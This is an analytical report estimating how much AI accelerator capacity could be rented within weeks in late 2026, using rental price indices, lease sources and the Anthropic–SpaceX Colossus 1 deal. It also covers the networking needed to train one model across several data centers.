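The largest gap in the evidence is how many chips Microsoft and Amazon rent out. Together they probably had around 4.4 million H100e in service at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI says it is unclear how hyperscalers prioritize between renting chips out and using them for their own laboratories and products. If the two rented out between half and nine-tenths of their chips, they supplied 2.2 to 4 million. Adding Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and 1 to 2 million for the smaller clouds gives 5.5 to 8.5 million H100e rented to outsiders, or 40% to 60% of the running stock. Counting each chip only under its owner avoids double counting, since Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and then rents them to its own customers.

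Much of that rented capacity was already under long contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic alone accounted for about 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025. The table divides the running stock on this basis, using the midpoint of each range to calculate the total. The 2026 column is a projection. The ranges are judgments based on the estimates above, and their high ends cannot all be true at once.

| Use of the running stock | End of 2025 (about 14 million H100e) | End of 2026 (about 35 million H100e) |
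|---|---|---|
| Owners' own laboratories and products | 35–45% (5–6 million) | 30–45% (10–16 million) |
| Rented on long contracts | 20–40% (3–6 million) | 25–50% (9–18 million) |
| Other: shorter rentals, small clouds, Chinese fleets, unknown users | 15–40% (2–6 million) | 10–35% (4–12 million) |

The first two rows are getting harder to tell apart. SpaceX's entire Colossus 1 data center moved from the first to the second when Anthropic rented it in May 2026. Anthropic has also ordered TPUs directly from Broadcom, and CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that a one-gigawatt deployment for Anthropic is under way. That is about 1.4 million H100e if all the chips are TPUv7s. Those chips are committed whether Anthropic owns them or leases them from investors, so the distinction matters little to someone trying to rent at short notice.

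## Estimating how much could be rented within weeks

A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP spread over 90 days needs about 184,000 H100e. That is little more than 1% of the chips running at the end of 2025, and about 0.5% of the 35 million or so that should be running at the end of 2026, but almost every running chip already has a user. A renter in a hurry is limited by releasable capacity, the part of the installed stock that a new customer could obtain within a stated number of weeks. Nobody publishes a figure for it, so an assessor has to estimate how much each source of chips could supply and add up the estimates.

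### Why an idle chip can be unavailable

Many accelerators are idle for hours or days at a time. *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* (Sherman, 2026), an opinion article, contrasts large companies' idle chips with startups that cannot get any. The 95% is more plausible as the share of time that chips are idle than as the share of chips nobody needs, and in either case few of those chips are for rent.

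A company that reserves a chip usually pays for it whether or not it uses it, and the provider must keep the chip ready. The provider therefore cannot promise the chip to another customer for three months, even if it has been idle all week. Renters also hold on to chips they are not using when they doubt they could get them back. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI laboratories find GPUs to rent, saw this in early 2026, when on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU and the customers who held it would not give it up despite higher prices (*The Great GPU Shortage*, 2026).

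A higher bid may not persuade the provider to evict a customer either. Neoclouds borrow against their long contracts and match the length of each loan to its contract, so an eviction could get the provider into trouble with its lenders as well as with the customer.

### How scarce chips were in 2026

In early 2025 SemiAnalysis called GPU rental a buyers' market. A year later, it was hard to find even 64 H100s or H200s (eight machines), and half the providers SemiAnalysis asked had nothing left. The H200 is an H100 with more memory and the same arithmetic speed. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

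Short-term prices rose much faster. Ornn, which publishes an index of GPU rents, put Nvidia's newer Blackwell-generation B200 chip at $2.31 an hour in early March. Six weeks later it was $4.95, as the investor Tunguz noted. It reached $6.38 by early September and $8.92 by early December, according to Сизов (2026), *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported that by November, startups that lease computing and resell it were already finding it harder to get enough, and some had begun buying chips.

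Then, in late November, SemiAnalysis told its clients that it saw signs of falling prices, citing SpaceX as its main example. According to Parekh, SpaceX cut the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15 or more per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its biggest customers already pay. Parekh also reports that Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and that SpaceX began offering them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour. Neither company has confirmed this.

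On November 30, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also described a sudden excess of supply. On December 3, its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers who said that some AI startups were quietly looking for tenants. *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026) reports that one of the resellers is a well-known startup with revenue of tens of millions of dollars a month, and that multi-year contract prices have fallen considerably.

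This was not yet a glut. By Ornn's measure, the B200's rent fell about 9% from its early November peak by late November, but in early December it was still 40% above its level three months before. Ornn's head of markets described a single small dip, and the head of research at Silicon Data, a rival index company, said he had seen no effect on demand. McKay cautions that these indices draw mostly on neoclouds, which are much smaller than the hyperscalers.

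Order size seems to matter a great deal. Elon Musk said on November 28 that prices were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer, while some tightly connected clusters had become significantly more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk sells these clusters, so he has an interest in saying this, but his claim fits the price cuts, which applied to small clusters. If he is right, the market has loosened for ordinary customers but tightened for anyone who wants the kind of cluster a frontier run needs.

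### Why the price indices disagree

SpaceX's $5 is below Ornn's November 24 price of $6.53 for the H200. Whether that makes it a bargain depends on how well Ornn's figure represents the market, and indexes built in different ways give very different prices.

Ornn's index uses only completed rentals. Chowdhry (2026), in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*, reports that it tracks spot prices, meaning prices for capacity delivered now. Silicon Data uses a broader set of prices. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Silicon Data Launches World's First Daily GPU Rental Index* reports that the company's first daily index, for the H100, drew on 3.5 million prices from rental platforms and adjusted them for the exact chip version, the location and the conditions on each platform. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month about one-year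 H100 contracts. It also publishes an hourly weighted average that combines prices from clouds and marketplaces with survey results, as its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* explains.

Prices in completed rentals can differ a lot from advertised prices, even for the most common chip. In mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price across 36 listings from 34 providers was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Advertised prices include offers that nobody has accepted, and they change slowly because a provider usually keeps its on-demand price fixed until its machines are nearly all full or too many are empty. Prices in completed deals follow the market more closely, but there are fewer such deals, so a few urgent customers can raise the average.

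The price also depends on the length of the contract. In early December Ornn's price for the B200 was $8.92, about a third higher than the SemiAnalysis figure of $6.62. A customer who needs chips this week pays a price raised by the current shortage, whereas a longer contract averages over months in which prices may fall.

These differences can put Ornn's and Silicon Data's prices dollars apart on the H200, which fewer customers rent than the H100. Ornn's late-November H200 price was 2.4 times the mid-October price of completed H100 rentals, though the two chips have the same arithmetic speed. The H200's larger memory adds value, especially for inference, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Ornn's figure more likely reflects a few short-notice deals during a shortage. SpaceX's $5 is not a discount compared with the H100 price.

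No public price covers a deal for 100,000 chips. Rentals are private agreements, as SemiAnalysis noted in July, and large ones rarely become public. Exchanges are now working with the index companies to let investors trade GPU time (Wong and Graham, 2026, *The GPU compute index race begins*), which should improve the data. For now, an index is useful for seeing whether chips are getting scarcer, but much less useful for predicting what a surge would cost.

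### Where the chips could come from

The estimates below are for early December 2026 and use two deadlines, four weeks and 13 weeks. Few inputs were measured directly, so each calculation includes its assumptions, which an assessor can replace.

**On-demand machines and bookable clusters** are the quickest source, with delays of hours or days, but they are mostly capacity left over from longer contracts. Some providers, such as Runpod and Lambda, specialize in flexible rentals, but SemiAnalysis finds that most of the business by value is in contracts of three months or more, and large neoclouds prefer at least a year. Outside customers probably rent 14 to 21 million H100e at the end of 2026, if their share of capacity is the same as a year earlier. If a twentieth of those are on shorter terms, and 2% to 10% of that twentieth is free, about 15,000 to 100,000 H100e are available, compared with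 almost none in March.

**Spot capacity** adds nothing to this total because it consists of the same unrented machines, offered on worse terms. It isn't reliably cheap either. In early 2026, customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for a B200 on AWS's spot market.

**Expiring leases** free chips on a schedule. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and 2.7 times as much was added that year as in 2024. About 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, so about 5 million were added in 2024. If customers rented half of those on two- and three-year terms, which end in 2026 and 2027, about 24,000 H100e would come off contract in an average week during those two years.

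Most tenants renew, though. SemiAnalysis found AI laboratories renewing their old H100 and H200 clusters, in some cases at the price agreed two or three years earlier, and some customers signed for four more years. If between 5% and 20% of expiring chips reach a new customer, new customers could rent 5,000 to 20,000 H100e within four weeks and 15,000 to 60,000 within 13 weeks.

**Sublets** come from developers who rented too many servers. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis had heard of renters dividing up their clusters and subletting the pieces because prices made it profitable. By December, renters were subletting to recover losses. One broker expects developers to rent out their chips whenever they are not training a model, which would make sublets a regular source of supply. Suppose that renters other than OpenAI and Anthropic hold about 5 million H100e and would sublet 1% to 4% of them, or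 50,000 to 200,000 H100e. Perhaps only half of that could change hands in four weeks, since the original provider may have to agree and each cluster needs a new setup.

**Newly installed chips** are the largest flow. At recent sales rates, 500,000 to 600,000 H100e start running every week. Nearly all have a customer before they arrive, but the unsold servers reported in November suggest that a few do not. If 1% to 3% were uncommitted, a new renter could get 20,000 to 70,000 H100e in four weeks and 65,000 to 230,000 in 13 weeks. This supply should grow, as JPMorgan expects shipments of AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. Parekh suggests that the large number of new Nvidia chips on the way is one reason SpaceX cut its rents early.

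**Contracts that either side can end** could release a large block, but the notice period is long compared with a surge. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic on such terms. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (2026), in *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金*, reports from Anthropic's prospectus that the fixed terms of some of these contracts end in January and March 2027, after which either company can leave with 90 days' written notice. Those chips would become available between April and June unless both sides agreed to end the contracts sooner, so they add nothing to either column.

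Two further sources do not fit the categories. One is SpaceX's 50,000 H200s, which count as 50,000 H100e, and the other is computing in Asia that a new US rule on remote access has closed to Chinese customers. Finn Puklowski, who runs the neocloud General Compute, guessed that about one gigawatt of the Asian computing, or roughly a million H100e, might return to the market. He called that a lot but not enough for an extreme glut. Because this is one executive's guess, the table uses a wide range, and because much of the capacity may already have new tenants, it counts only 0% to 10% of it in four weeks and 5% to 30% in 13 weeks.

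| Source | Typical delay | Within 4 weeks (H100e) | Within 13 weeks (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand and bookable clusters | Hours to days | 15,000–100,000 | 15,000–100,000 |
| Spot | Minutes to hours | Already counted above | Already counted above |
| Expiring leases | Weeks, on a known date | 5,000–20,000 | 15,000–60,000 |
| Sublets | Days to weeks | 25,000–100,000 | 50,000–200,000 |
| Newly installed chips | Weeks to months | 20,000–70,000 | 65,000–230,000 |
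| Contracts with 90 days' notice | Three months or more | 0 | 0 |
| SpaceX's H200s | Early 2027 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Capacity freed in Asia | Unknown | 0–100,000 | 50,000–300,000 |
| Total | | 65,000–390,000 | 245,000–940,000 |

The totals are between 0.2% and 2.7% of the running stock, and they depend heavily on the date. The same estimate for March 2026 would have almost nothing in the first row, nothing in the row for new chips and very little in the row for expiring leases, probably a few tens of thousands of H100e in all. Releasable capacity can therefore change tenfold in a year when the number of running chips only doubles or triples, so an estimate more than a few months old is not much use.

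### What a single buyer could get

One buyer would not get everything in the table, because other customers want the same chips and some sellers would refuse a short contract or a buyer they don't know. If a determined buyer rented a third of the total, it would have 20,000 to 130,000 H100e after four weeks and 80,000 to 310,000 after 13 weeks. The run needs 184,000, so four weeks would be too short even at the top of the range, but 13 weeks might be enough.

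The largest block known to be on offer, SpaceX's 50,000 H200s, is 27% of what the run needs. At 35% utilization, these chips would perform about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. That is well short of the frontier in late 2026, but enough to match Grok 4 on Epoch AI's central trend. They would pass a cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 16 hours. The small clusters that have been getting cheaper are far less useful. A cluster of 5,000 Blackwell chips is equivalent to about 12,500 H100e, so the run would need 15 of them, all available at the same time and probably at different sites.

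A buyer who can accept a 270-day run needs only 61,000 H100e, little more than SpaceX's block. Assessors should therefore check whether the renter has a deadline before ruling out a surge on the grounds that no one could find 184,000 chips.

The estimate also leaves out the possibility that a large owner will rent out a fleet it had been using itself. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 in May 2026 involved about 300,000 H100e, close to the table's maximum for a single buyer over a whole quarter, although even 64 GPUs were hard to find that spring. The table covers only the open market, so an assessor should separately list the few companies that could supply a frontier run on their own.

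### How one large buyer would move the price

A buyer that wants more chips than are free must persuade other renters to give theirs up. How far the price has to rise depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which renters cut back when the price goes up by 1%. If the buyer needs to take a share x of the chips in a market with elasticity e, the price has to be multiplied by

(1 − x)^(−1/e)

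Suppose there are a million H100e on short-term rentals, 60,000 of them are free, and the buyer wants 184,000 from this part of the market alone. The other renters would have to give up 124,000, or about an eighth. If the elasticity of their demand is 1, the price rises by 14%. At 0.3 it rises by about 55%, and at 0.15 it more than doubles.

Nobody has measured the elasticity, but the low values look more realistic. SemiAnalysis argues that demand is relatively inelastic for now because AI tools are worth many times what they cost to run. This fits the spring of 2026, when the B200's rent more than doubled in six weeks while the world's stock of chips kept growing. Tunguz found that the price jumps coincided with major model releases, which suggests that a sudden increase in demand from a few companies is enough to cause them.

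The buyer would probably find no GPUs available before it saw posted prices rise much, because providers change on-demand rates only occasionally. It could instead sign a one-year contract, which providers prefer and which opens up a much bigger pool of chips, but a renter who needs three months of computing would then pay for four times as much as it uses. In a tight market, sellers also ask for money up front, in some long contracts more than 20% of the total. A government or a very rich company may be able to tolerate these terms, so price alone is a weak barrier to such buyers, though a stronger one to a startup.

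### How a compute cap would change the pool

These figures are all for a market without a cap. A cap would stop some of the work that now runs on the chips, which would probably increase releasable capacity by a lot at first.

OpenAI and Anthropic may be using 9 to 12 million H100e by the end of 2026. If half goes to research, as it did at OpenAI in 2025, that is 4.5 to 6 million. Final training runs probably use less than a tenth of that, so capping the size of runs without restricting smaller experiments would free at most about 500,000 H100e. A stricter cap that stopped half of all research computing would free 2 to 3 million from these two companies alone, several times the 13-week total in the table.

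Much of this would move to inference, since the same chips can answer customers' questions. How much depends on whether people use more AI when it gets cheaper, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Phillips (2026) points out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rents moved in the opposite direction from the prices of AI tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies bill for. By Parekh's figures, the B200's rent rose 48% after late August while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. This fits with customers using many more tokens as prices fell, which would keep the chips busy. But McKay cites data from OpenRouter and Ramp, two companies that track AI purchases, showing that total spending has stalled because use has not grown fast enough to make up for falling prices.

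If inference absorbed three-quarters of the freed chips, 125,000 to 750,000 H100e would remain. A laboratory that had to stop training would still owe rent on contracts lasting four or five years, so it would have a stronger reason to sublet than the startups of December 2026 had. Prices would fall, and a renter willing to break the cap might find in a week as many chips as would take three months to find today. The monitoring rules in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would affect who could use the freed chips unnoticed, but not how many were available.

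The increase would eventually end, because developers that could no longer train larger models would order fewer chips, and data centers planned around those orders might never open. But chips already on order would keep arriving for a year or more, so the pool would be largest soon after the cap took effect, when inspectors would have the least practice.

Companies that already have many chips could reassign them, so they would have little use for this pool. The pool would matter most to developers that had few chips when the cap began and to governments without a large AI industry.

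## Anthropic's rental of the Colossus 1 data center in May 2026

On May 6, 2026, during that spring's GPU shortage, Anthropic announced that it would rent all the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Anthropic would get over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of capacity "within the month". Elon Musk's AI company xAI had built the site to train its Grok models, and SpaceX acquired the site when it bought xAI in February 2026.

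Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates the site's capacity at about 276,000 H100e, from roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 B200s. That was between 1% and 2% of the AI chip capacity running worldwide at the time, and 1.5 times the 184,000 H100e needed for a 90-day run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Colossus 1 seems to be the largest block of running chips that anyone has rented so quickly. Anthropic's announcement lists bigger agreements, including one with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts, but they mostly cover capacity that the partners still had to install. Amazon was to deliver nearly one gigawatt by the end of 2026, and Google and Broadcom were to start delivering their 5 gigawatts in 2027.

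There is less evidence about when Anthropic began using the chips at Colossus 1. Epoch AI assumes June 1, based on the promise in the announcement, and SpaceX's accounts support a date not much later. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that an unnamed "Customer B" accounted for 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter. Bloomberg later identified this customer as Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic reached that share even though the deal had been public for less than eight weeks when the quarter closed and it was still paying a reduced fee, so much of the capacity had probably arrived by then.

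### The terms

SpaceX disclosed the price on May 20, in its filing to sell shares to the public. In the passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity ramps up. The contracts cover parts of Colossus 2 as well. SpaceX's final prospectus in June gave a total of about 325,000 GPUs, which leaves roughly 95,000 at Colossus 2. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said the company would add GB200s there throughout June, as The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports. (GB200 is Nvidia's name for a module containing B200 chips.)

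The contract was for three years and worth about $45 billion, but either side could leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months, so the firm commitment was about six months. Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease and said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. Six months cost $7.5 billion at the full rate, and somewhat less with the ramp-up. A 90-day training run could have finished well before SpaceX was able to take the chips back.

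SpaceX also wanted the exit clause. Musk said "we might need it back at some point" if computing became very scarce, according to Asianet Newsable. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked why SpaceX had not filed the contracts in full, the company replied that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier computing was in short supply.

The price averaged about $5.30 per GPU-hour across old and new chips. If the Colossus 2 chips were all B200s, the contract covered about 510,000 H100e at roughly $3.30 per H100e-hour, about 40% above the price of an H100 on a one-year contract in March. Rising rents that spring account for some of the difference, but an analyst at Moody's also said in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that SpaceX could charge a premium to customers who needed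 computing immediately.

### Why the site was free

On the day of the announcement, Musk explained the rental by saying that his company had already moved training to Colossus 2, the newer site. In its filing, SpaceX likewise reported that Grok 5 was in training there, and described the rental as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity". The Next Web wrote that use of the Grok chatbot had reportedly dropped, which would have left the old site with fewer customers to serve.

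Five weeks later, Bloomberg gave a less flattering account, which Constantin (2026) summarizes in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. SpaceX had planned to train on three campuses joined as one cluster, but the links between Colossus 1 and the other two, more than 10 miles away, were too slow. The network inside Colossus 1 was aging, and the site mixed several generations of Nvidia chips, while the newer campuses used only Blackwell chips.

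Both accounts can be true, because slow links and mixed chips are good reasons to move training elsewhere. The difference still matters to an assessor. If laboratories vacate a site whenever they open a better one, good training sites will come up for rent fairly often. If they give up only sites that are bad for training, the capacity that is easiest to rent at short notice will also be the least suitable for a frontier run.

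Anthropic had much less reason to care about the network. It said the new capacity would go to subscribers of Claude, its AI model, and it raised their usage limits the same day. Ji, in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, describes an urgent need for that capacity, with annualized revenue above $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, and core services down about 0.9% of the time, or almost 80 hours a year. In inference, a small group of machines can answer a customer's question without waiting for the rest of the building, so Anthropic could put each group to work as soon as it was ready. A training run would have needed the whole site to work in step. The rental is therefore good evidence that a new tenant can get access to a quarter of a million chips within weeks, but weak evidence about how soon it could train on them.

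### How much training the site could have done

At 35% utilization, 276,000 H100e perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days. A training run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take two months. The reported problems would reduce the compute performed, though by how much is open to dispute.

Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*, drawing on a report by the South Korean bank Mirae Asset Securities, attributes the data center's inefficiency mainly to its mixture of chips. When every chip gets an equal share of each training step, the faster ones sit idle until the slower ones finish. According to the article, xAI's utilization was reportedly 11%, compared with 40% or more at Meta and Google.

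The mix of chips alone cannot explain a figure as low as 11%. If every chip got an equal share of the work, each of the 30,000 B200s would run at the speed of an H100, and the site would perform like 230,000 H100s instead of 276,000. That loss of about a sixth would reduce 35% to 29%. A tenant could recover some of it by giving the faster chips more work, or could leave them out and train on the 200,000 H100s and H200s, which have the same arithmetic speed. The remaining gap must come from the network, the software, or idle chips. The article does not explain how the 11% was measured, and if the measurement included idle chips, it is a poor guide to what a busy tenant could achieve.

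| Assumption | Utilization | FLOP in 30 days | FLOP in 90 days | Days to match Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training run | 35% | 2.5 × 10^26 | 7.5 × 10^26 | 60 |
| All chips slowed to the H100's speed | 29% | 2.1 × 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^26 | 72 |
| Slow network as well | 20% | 1.4 × 10^26 | 4.3 × 10^26 | 105 |
| The reported 11% | 11% | 0.8 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 191 |

Grok 4 is a reason to doubt the bottom row. xAI almost certainly trained it at Colossus 1, which held about 200,000 H100e from February 2025 until shortly after the model's release in July. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 246 million H100-hours, which would have occupied the entire site for 51 days, at more than 50% utilization. That estimate is uncertain, and some of the training was probably reinforcement learning, which puts less load on the network. Still, a site that had produced the largest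 known training run of its time cannot have been useless for training. The slow links Bloomberg described were between Colossus 1 and other campuses, and a tenant using only Colossus 1 would not need them.

The utilization rates in the lower rows would delay a frontier run by months, but they would do almost nothing to keep the site under a strict compute cap. Even at 11% utilization, the site would pass 10^24 FLOP in about nine hours.

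### Renting compared with building

Colossus 1 is also famous for how quickly it was built. According to SpaceX's filing, the first Colossus cluster took 122 days to build, and later ones took 91 and 64 days. Satellite images roughly confirm the first figure. Epoch AI dates the start of work to April 24, 2024, when a new road appeared at a former Electrolux factory, and puts the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in operation by September 2, 131 days later.

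The next 100,000 chips took longer by the calendar. Epoch AI counts them as running from February 17, 2025, 168 days after the first batch. If this was the cluster reported to have taken 91 days, the company's count probably covers only the installation, or the chips were running for some time before anyone announced it. Such figures tend to leave out the time spent finding a site, waiting for electricity and ordering chips, which a builder starting from nothing would also need.

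Anthropic took over almost three times as many H100e as the first cluster held, and Epoch AI assumes this took less than four weeks. If a tenant then needed a month to get the chips working as one machine and two months to match Grok 4's compute, the whole project would take a little under four months from the announcement. A builder who installed the same number of chips in 122 days would need seven months, and one who matched the 64-day record would need about five. Renting would therefore save about three months compared with the first builder and just over a month compared with the second.

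The four weeks do not include the negotiation, and neither company has said how long that took. Musk, who had earlier called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", said he agreed to the lease only after spending time with its team. A surge on this scale requires one owner willing to deal with that particular customer and a site that is ready to use. Colossus 1 was not fully ready in September 2025, when xAI, which still owned it, was replacing the cooling equipment. Epoch AI cut its estimate of the running capacity to 209,000 H100e, and full capacity returned only in November. The last of the old chillers were gone by February 2026, three months before Anthropic rented the site.

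### SpaceX's rental business by December 2026

SpaceX found two more tenants within weeks. Shortly before its shares began trading on June 12, it disclosed that Google would pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and related hardware. According to ARY News' *Google to pay SpaceX $920 million monthly for AI compute hardware*, the lease runs from October 2026 to June 2029, so Google waited almost four months for its chips. It pays about $11.50 per GPU-hour, more than twice Anthropic's average, probably because its chips are newer. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection, a startup that makes open-source models, signed later in June for $150 million a month and got immediate access to chips at Colossus 2. At Google's price, that would pay for about 18,000 GPUs. A much smaller company could therefore also get chips quickly, though far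 fewer than a frontier run needs.

Anthropic's lease has grown the most. *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's maximum spending had reached $84.5 billion by late September. Anthropic's stock-market filing in October put the maximum at $120.5 billion. The monthly bill was due to reach about $3.1 billion in December, 2.5 times the original rate. If Anthropic pays Google's price for the additional chips, it has added about 220,000 GPUs, a second expansion nearly as large as Colossus 1. The fixed terms, which at first lasted three months, now run into early 2027.

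Renting out computing has changed SpaceX's finances. Revenue from its AI business nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*), and Customer B alone brought in about $5 billion. By late November, the company was making more than half its money from renting computing to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *'Sell compute because we can't compete'*). Musk said that month that Google wants more capacity, although Google can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). In July, Meta was also reportedly in talks to lease computing to Anthropic, for up to $10 billion over two years.

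The original deal was public from the first day because Anthropic wanted to tell its customers about the higher limits. The price became public two weeks later because SpaceX was about to sell shares. The expansion took longer to become public. SpaceX's quarterly reports since June do not name Anthropic, and most of the new terms came out only when Anthropic prepared its own listing. Satellite images did not reveal the deal, as Epoch AI found no major change at the site between February and mid-June. Two private companies that were not selling shares or trying to reassure customers might not have announced the deal or its expansion.

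Anthropic does not seem to want all of these chips for long. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, and told investors that this costs "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It plans to replace the short-term chips as its own leased data centers open. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) predicts that the SpaceX lease will be the first it gives up. The 50,000 H200s that Anthropic has reportedly decided not to keep match Epoch AI's count of H200s at Colossus 1, so they are probably the same chips. If so, part of the site will be available to rent again less than a year after Anthropic moved in.

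## Turning rented chips into one training run

Unlike Anthropic at Colossus 1, a renter who wants to train a frontier model still has weeks of work to do after the chips arrive. The number of weeks depends mostly on the network between the chips and on whether the team has done this work before.

### Why the chips must exchange data

Training repeats the same step hundreds of thousands of times. In each step the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure the errors in its predictions, and calculate gradients, which are proposed changes to every weight that would reduce those errors. Each group of chips calculates gradients from its own share of the batch, and the groups average their results before changing any weights. Without the averaging, every group would train a different model on a small part of the data.

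Inside a group, chips exchange data many times per step because a frontier model is too big for one chip. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 25 H100s. Engineers divide the model among the chips, and each chip has to wait for intermediate results from the others.

Large sites connect their GPUs with two networks, one within each rack and one between racks. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia racks at Meta's new Ohio site in which 72 GPUs act as a single accelerator. By the figures in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, each rack has 28.8 terabits per second of outside connections, or 400 gigabits per second per GPU. Sites like this can handle any run a renter is likely to attempt. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale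 Model Training* estimates that moving data will limit training only above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, some 20 times the compute of GPT-6 Astra.

### Splitting a run between two sites

Suppose a renter finds half its chips at one site and half at another. Each site can hold complete copies of the model, so the heaviest traffic stays indoors and only the averaging has to cross the gap. For a trillion-weight model at two bytes per value, each site must send the other 2 terabytes of gradients, or 16 terabits, in every step. If a step lasts 20 seconds and the transfer runs in the background, the link needs this speed in each direction:

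16 terabits ÷ 20 seconds = 0.8 terabits per second

Twenty seconds is a plausible length for a training step. A 90-day run would have about 390,000 steps of that length, compared with about 235,000 steps for DeepSeek-V3 by the arithmetic in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Five-second steps would need 3.2 terabits per second. With 20-second steps, a team that cannot overlap the transfer with the computing and wants to lose no more than 5% of its time would need 16 terabits per second.

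A 10-gigabit business internet connection would take 27 minutes to send the gradients from one 20-second step. On Epoch's figures, a dedicated pair of optical fibers can carry about 51 terabits per second, so sending those gradients every 20 seconds would use less than 2% of its capacity. Distance adds little delay, since a signal crosses 1,000 km of fiber in 5 milliseconds. Adding sites does not require faster links, because the sites can pass the gradients around a ring in which each link carries about one model's worth of data per step.

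The hard part in a surge is finding a fiber route between two particular buildings. Epoch estimates that burying new fiber costs about $53,000 per kilometer, which is trivial next to the cost of the chips. But digging and permits take far longer than a few weeks, so a renter depends on links that already exist.

Some of these links can now be rented along with the chips. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the neocloud WhiteFiber sells access to two data centers 83 km apart as a single cluster. At the 136 terabits per second given in WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), a webinar notice from the cluster's storage supplier, the link carries 170 times what the example needs.

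### Large companies already train across buildings

Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart as a test. Meta's Prometheus site, where it trained its Muse Wonder models, connects hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings with miles of fiber. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that clusters of this size are outgrowing single data centers across the industry.

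Epoch sketched a training run 100 times the size of Grok 4's, spread over 23 sites along 4,800 km of fiber. The network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers and at most five days to a 100-day run. Epoch still expects companies to prefer one big campus wherever they can get enough power, because every extra site complicates the engineering.

In all of these examples, the owners planned the links in advance. SpaceX also owned its sites, but it reportedly still could not connect Colossus 1 to its newer campuses quickly enough for training. A renter choosing from whatever is free that month would have less control than SpaceX, so an assessor should ask what fiber joins the available sites before treating them as one cluster.

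### Training with rare synchronization

Researchers have also tried to reduce the need for fast links. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then combine the changes each copy has made since the common starting point and continue training from the result. If they do this every 100 steps, the link in the example needs 8 gigabits per second instead of 800.

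In the original version, every site still had to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes the wait by sending updates through a central program, which combines whatever has arrived. Google used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026).

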